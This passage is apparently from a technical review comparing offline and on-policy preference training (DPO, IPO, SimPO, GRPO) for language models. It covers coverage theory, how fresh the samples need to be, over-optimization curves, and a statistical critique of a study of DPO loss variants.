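Song and colleagues prove that offline training can fail when the data cover too few of the responses a model might write. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes as the model changes. The paper describes each response by a list of features and compares how much these vary in the target model's responses and in the training samples. A high coverage number $C$ means that the samples rarely vary in some way that the target model's responses do, so most pairs provide little information about that variation.

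A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let $r$ be the model's distance from the target and set $C = e^{2r}$, a general upper bound in the analysis. Suppose a round of training on $n$ pairs leaves a distance of $\sqrt{C/n}$. The model starts at a distance of 5 and trains on 22,026 fresh pairs in each round.

| Round | Distance before | $C$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1.0 |
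| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

After the first round, the model is close enough to the target that its own samples are far more informative. If all 66,078 pairs had come from the starting model, $C$ would have stayed at 22,026 and the final distance would have been 0.58. Reaching 0.007 that way would take about 470 million pairs.

The theorem makes this comparison precise. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, any method limited to samples from the starting model needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs on the order of

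$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

On-policy DPO, which samples each new batch from the current model, needs on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is the worst-case coverage number for models within a distance $R$ of the target. Both methods need roughly $C$ pairs to make any progress, because neither can learn about responses that the starting model almost never writes. After that, greater precision is much cheaper for the on-policy method.

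The result depends on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the features must be fixed, whereas a real network learns its own. Training must be able to reach the target model, and the fresh pairs in every round must receive labels drawn from the true preferences.

Because of that last assumption, the theorem explains why it helps to have the raters label new samples, but not why resampling helps without new information. It therefore can't explain the results of Tang and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues, whose fresh labels came from a model trained on the stored pairs.

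Well-chosen stored data can also do better than the lower bound suggests. Kim and colleagues design a sampling distribution that covers all features and could be computed before training. When half of each batch comes from this distribution, two rounds are enough and the number of pairs no longer depends on $C$. The bound therefore reflects the starting model's poor coverage rather than a general weakness of stored pairs.

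In one experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, offline training achieved most of the gain that on-policy DPO did. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised the length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in three successive rounds.

On Reddit summaries, five rounds of on-policy DPO kept improving a small Pythia model, while offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass and then partly declined. The offline model repeated the first round's pairs, while the online model trained on five times as many different pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data.

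### How fresh the samples need to be

Generating new responses after every update is slow. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct required them. One copy of the model generated responses while a second was trained, and the researchers updated the first with the second's weights at fixed intervals.

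For mathematics problems, each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For 1,000 prompts from real chats, a reward model chose the best and worst of several answers. The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the Arena-Hard score.

| When the writing model was updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
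|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of the online gain on mathematics and 46% on each chat benchmark. The three refreshed mathematics models differ by no more than about one standard error, so weights up to 100 steps old were good enough. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. On chat, however, training was unstable when the weights were refreshed every 100 steps.

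GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, scored 58.1%, 75.2% and 54.3% on the three benchmarks. Online DPO did about as well, so the DPO loss doesn't explain why offline DPO did worse.

The preferred responses also lost little probability during online and semi-online training on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues think this is why adding an SFT term brought no benefit. Likelihood displacement may therefore matter less when the model trains on its own recent samples. But next-token entropy fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, so the model's predictions became more concentrated. Offline training showed no such fall, perhaps only because entropy was measured on the starting model's samples.

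The chat results need more caution because the reward model favoured long answers, and the models' answers grew longer during training. Length control removes only part of the resulting advantage. Online training on chat prompts also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Fresh samples kept the training close to the model's current chat answers, but didn't prevent the decline in maths, which the chat prompts didn't cover.

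### Training past the best point

The rising and falling curves in Tang and colleagues' experiment show over-optimization. This problem appeared earlier with wide beams, but here further training causes it. Offline methods show the same pattern even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss method SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate generally rose and then fell.

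With weak regularization, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of an epoch. They had not yet been trained on most of the pairs, so the decline didn't come from repeating data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately. IPO, which has a fixed target for the margin, was less prone to over-optimization, and its largest model showed little or none.

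A formula from earlier work on RLHF fits these curves well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, performance follows

$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. It rises until $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a peak but don't single out this formula.

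A developer could not have used the loss or reward accuracy to decide when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Park and colleagues' length penalty didn't prevent the decline.

The win rate followed the same pattern with the average log-ratio of preferred responses, rising as that average began to fall and dropping when it fell further. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement, but Im and colleagues' normalized loss improved chat performance while keeping the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant.

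Online training doesn't prevent over-optimization. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, its performance also rose and then fell, and the preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the stored pairs. Fresh samples keep the training data up to date as the policy changes, but the preference model can still misjudge them, and only new labels can correct those mistakes.

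### Could a different offline loss close the gap?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Li built the preference pairs from the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems, ran each version five times with different random seeds, and tested it with greedy decoding on 1,319 other problems. No version was significantly better than the original.

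| Loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation, points | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, a few could look significant by chance. Li therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. This protects against false discoveries but makes real improvements hard to detect. If another loss varied as much between runs as DPO did, the observed difference over five runs of each would have to be about 6 points to meet this threshold. For an 80% chance of meeting it, the true difference would need to be nearly 8 points. Li's claim that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference is far too optimistic.

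The study is therefore good evidence against very large gains from changing the loss on this task, but it can't rule out gains of several points. The two highest scores came from ORPO, which combines a preference term with SFT on the preferred response, and DPO-Positive, which penalizes lowering that response's likelihood. These scores fit the earlier argument for keeping preferred responses likely when few answers are correct, although neither passed the threshold.

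A bug also gave many runs the same data order whatever their seed, and 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical losses in all five runs. Yet the results list some variation in accuracy for every version, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure. After fixing the bug, Li repeated five of the methods with three seeds each. In these runs, IPO scored consistently higher (52.0% to 52.5%) than DPO (48.2% to 49.6%), although the main test had not distinguished between the two losses.

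Li's experiment, in which SimPO did poorly, wasn't a fair test of the method because it used $\beta = 0.1$, while Meng and colleagues typically used values between 2 and 2.5. With Li's $\beta$, reaching the target margin of 0.5 would require the preferred response's average log-probability to exceed the rejected response's by 5 nats per token, an enormous difference.

Online training did better than any of these offline losses on GSM8K. A version of GRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO in the repeated runs, 54.4% for SFT and 31.2% for the starting model. It used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO. On MATH, which wasn't part of the training data, the GRPO model scored 26.6% and the DPO model 26.5%.
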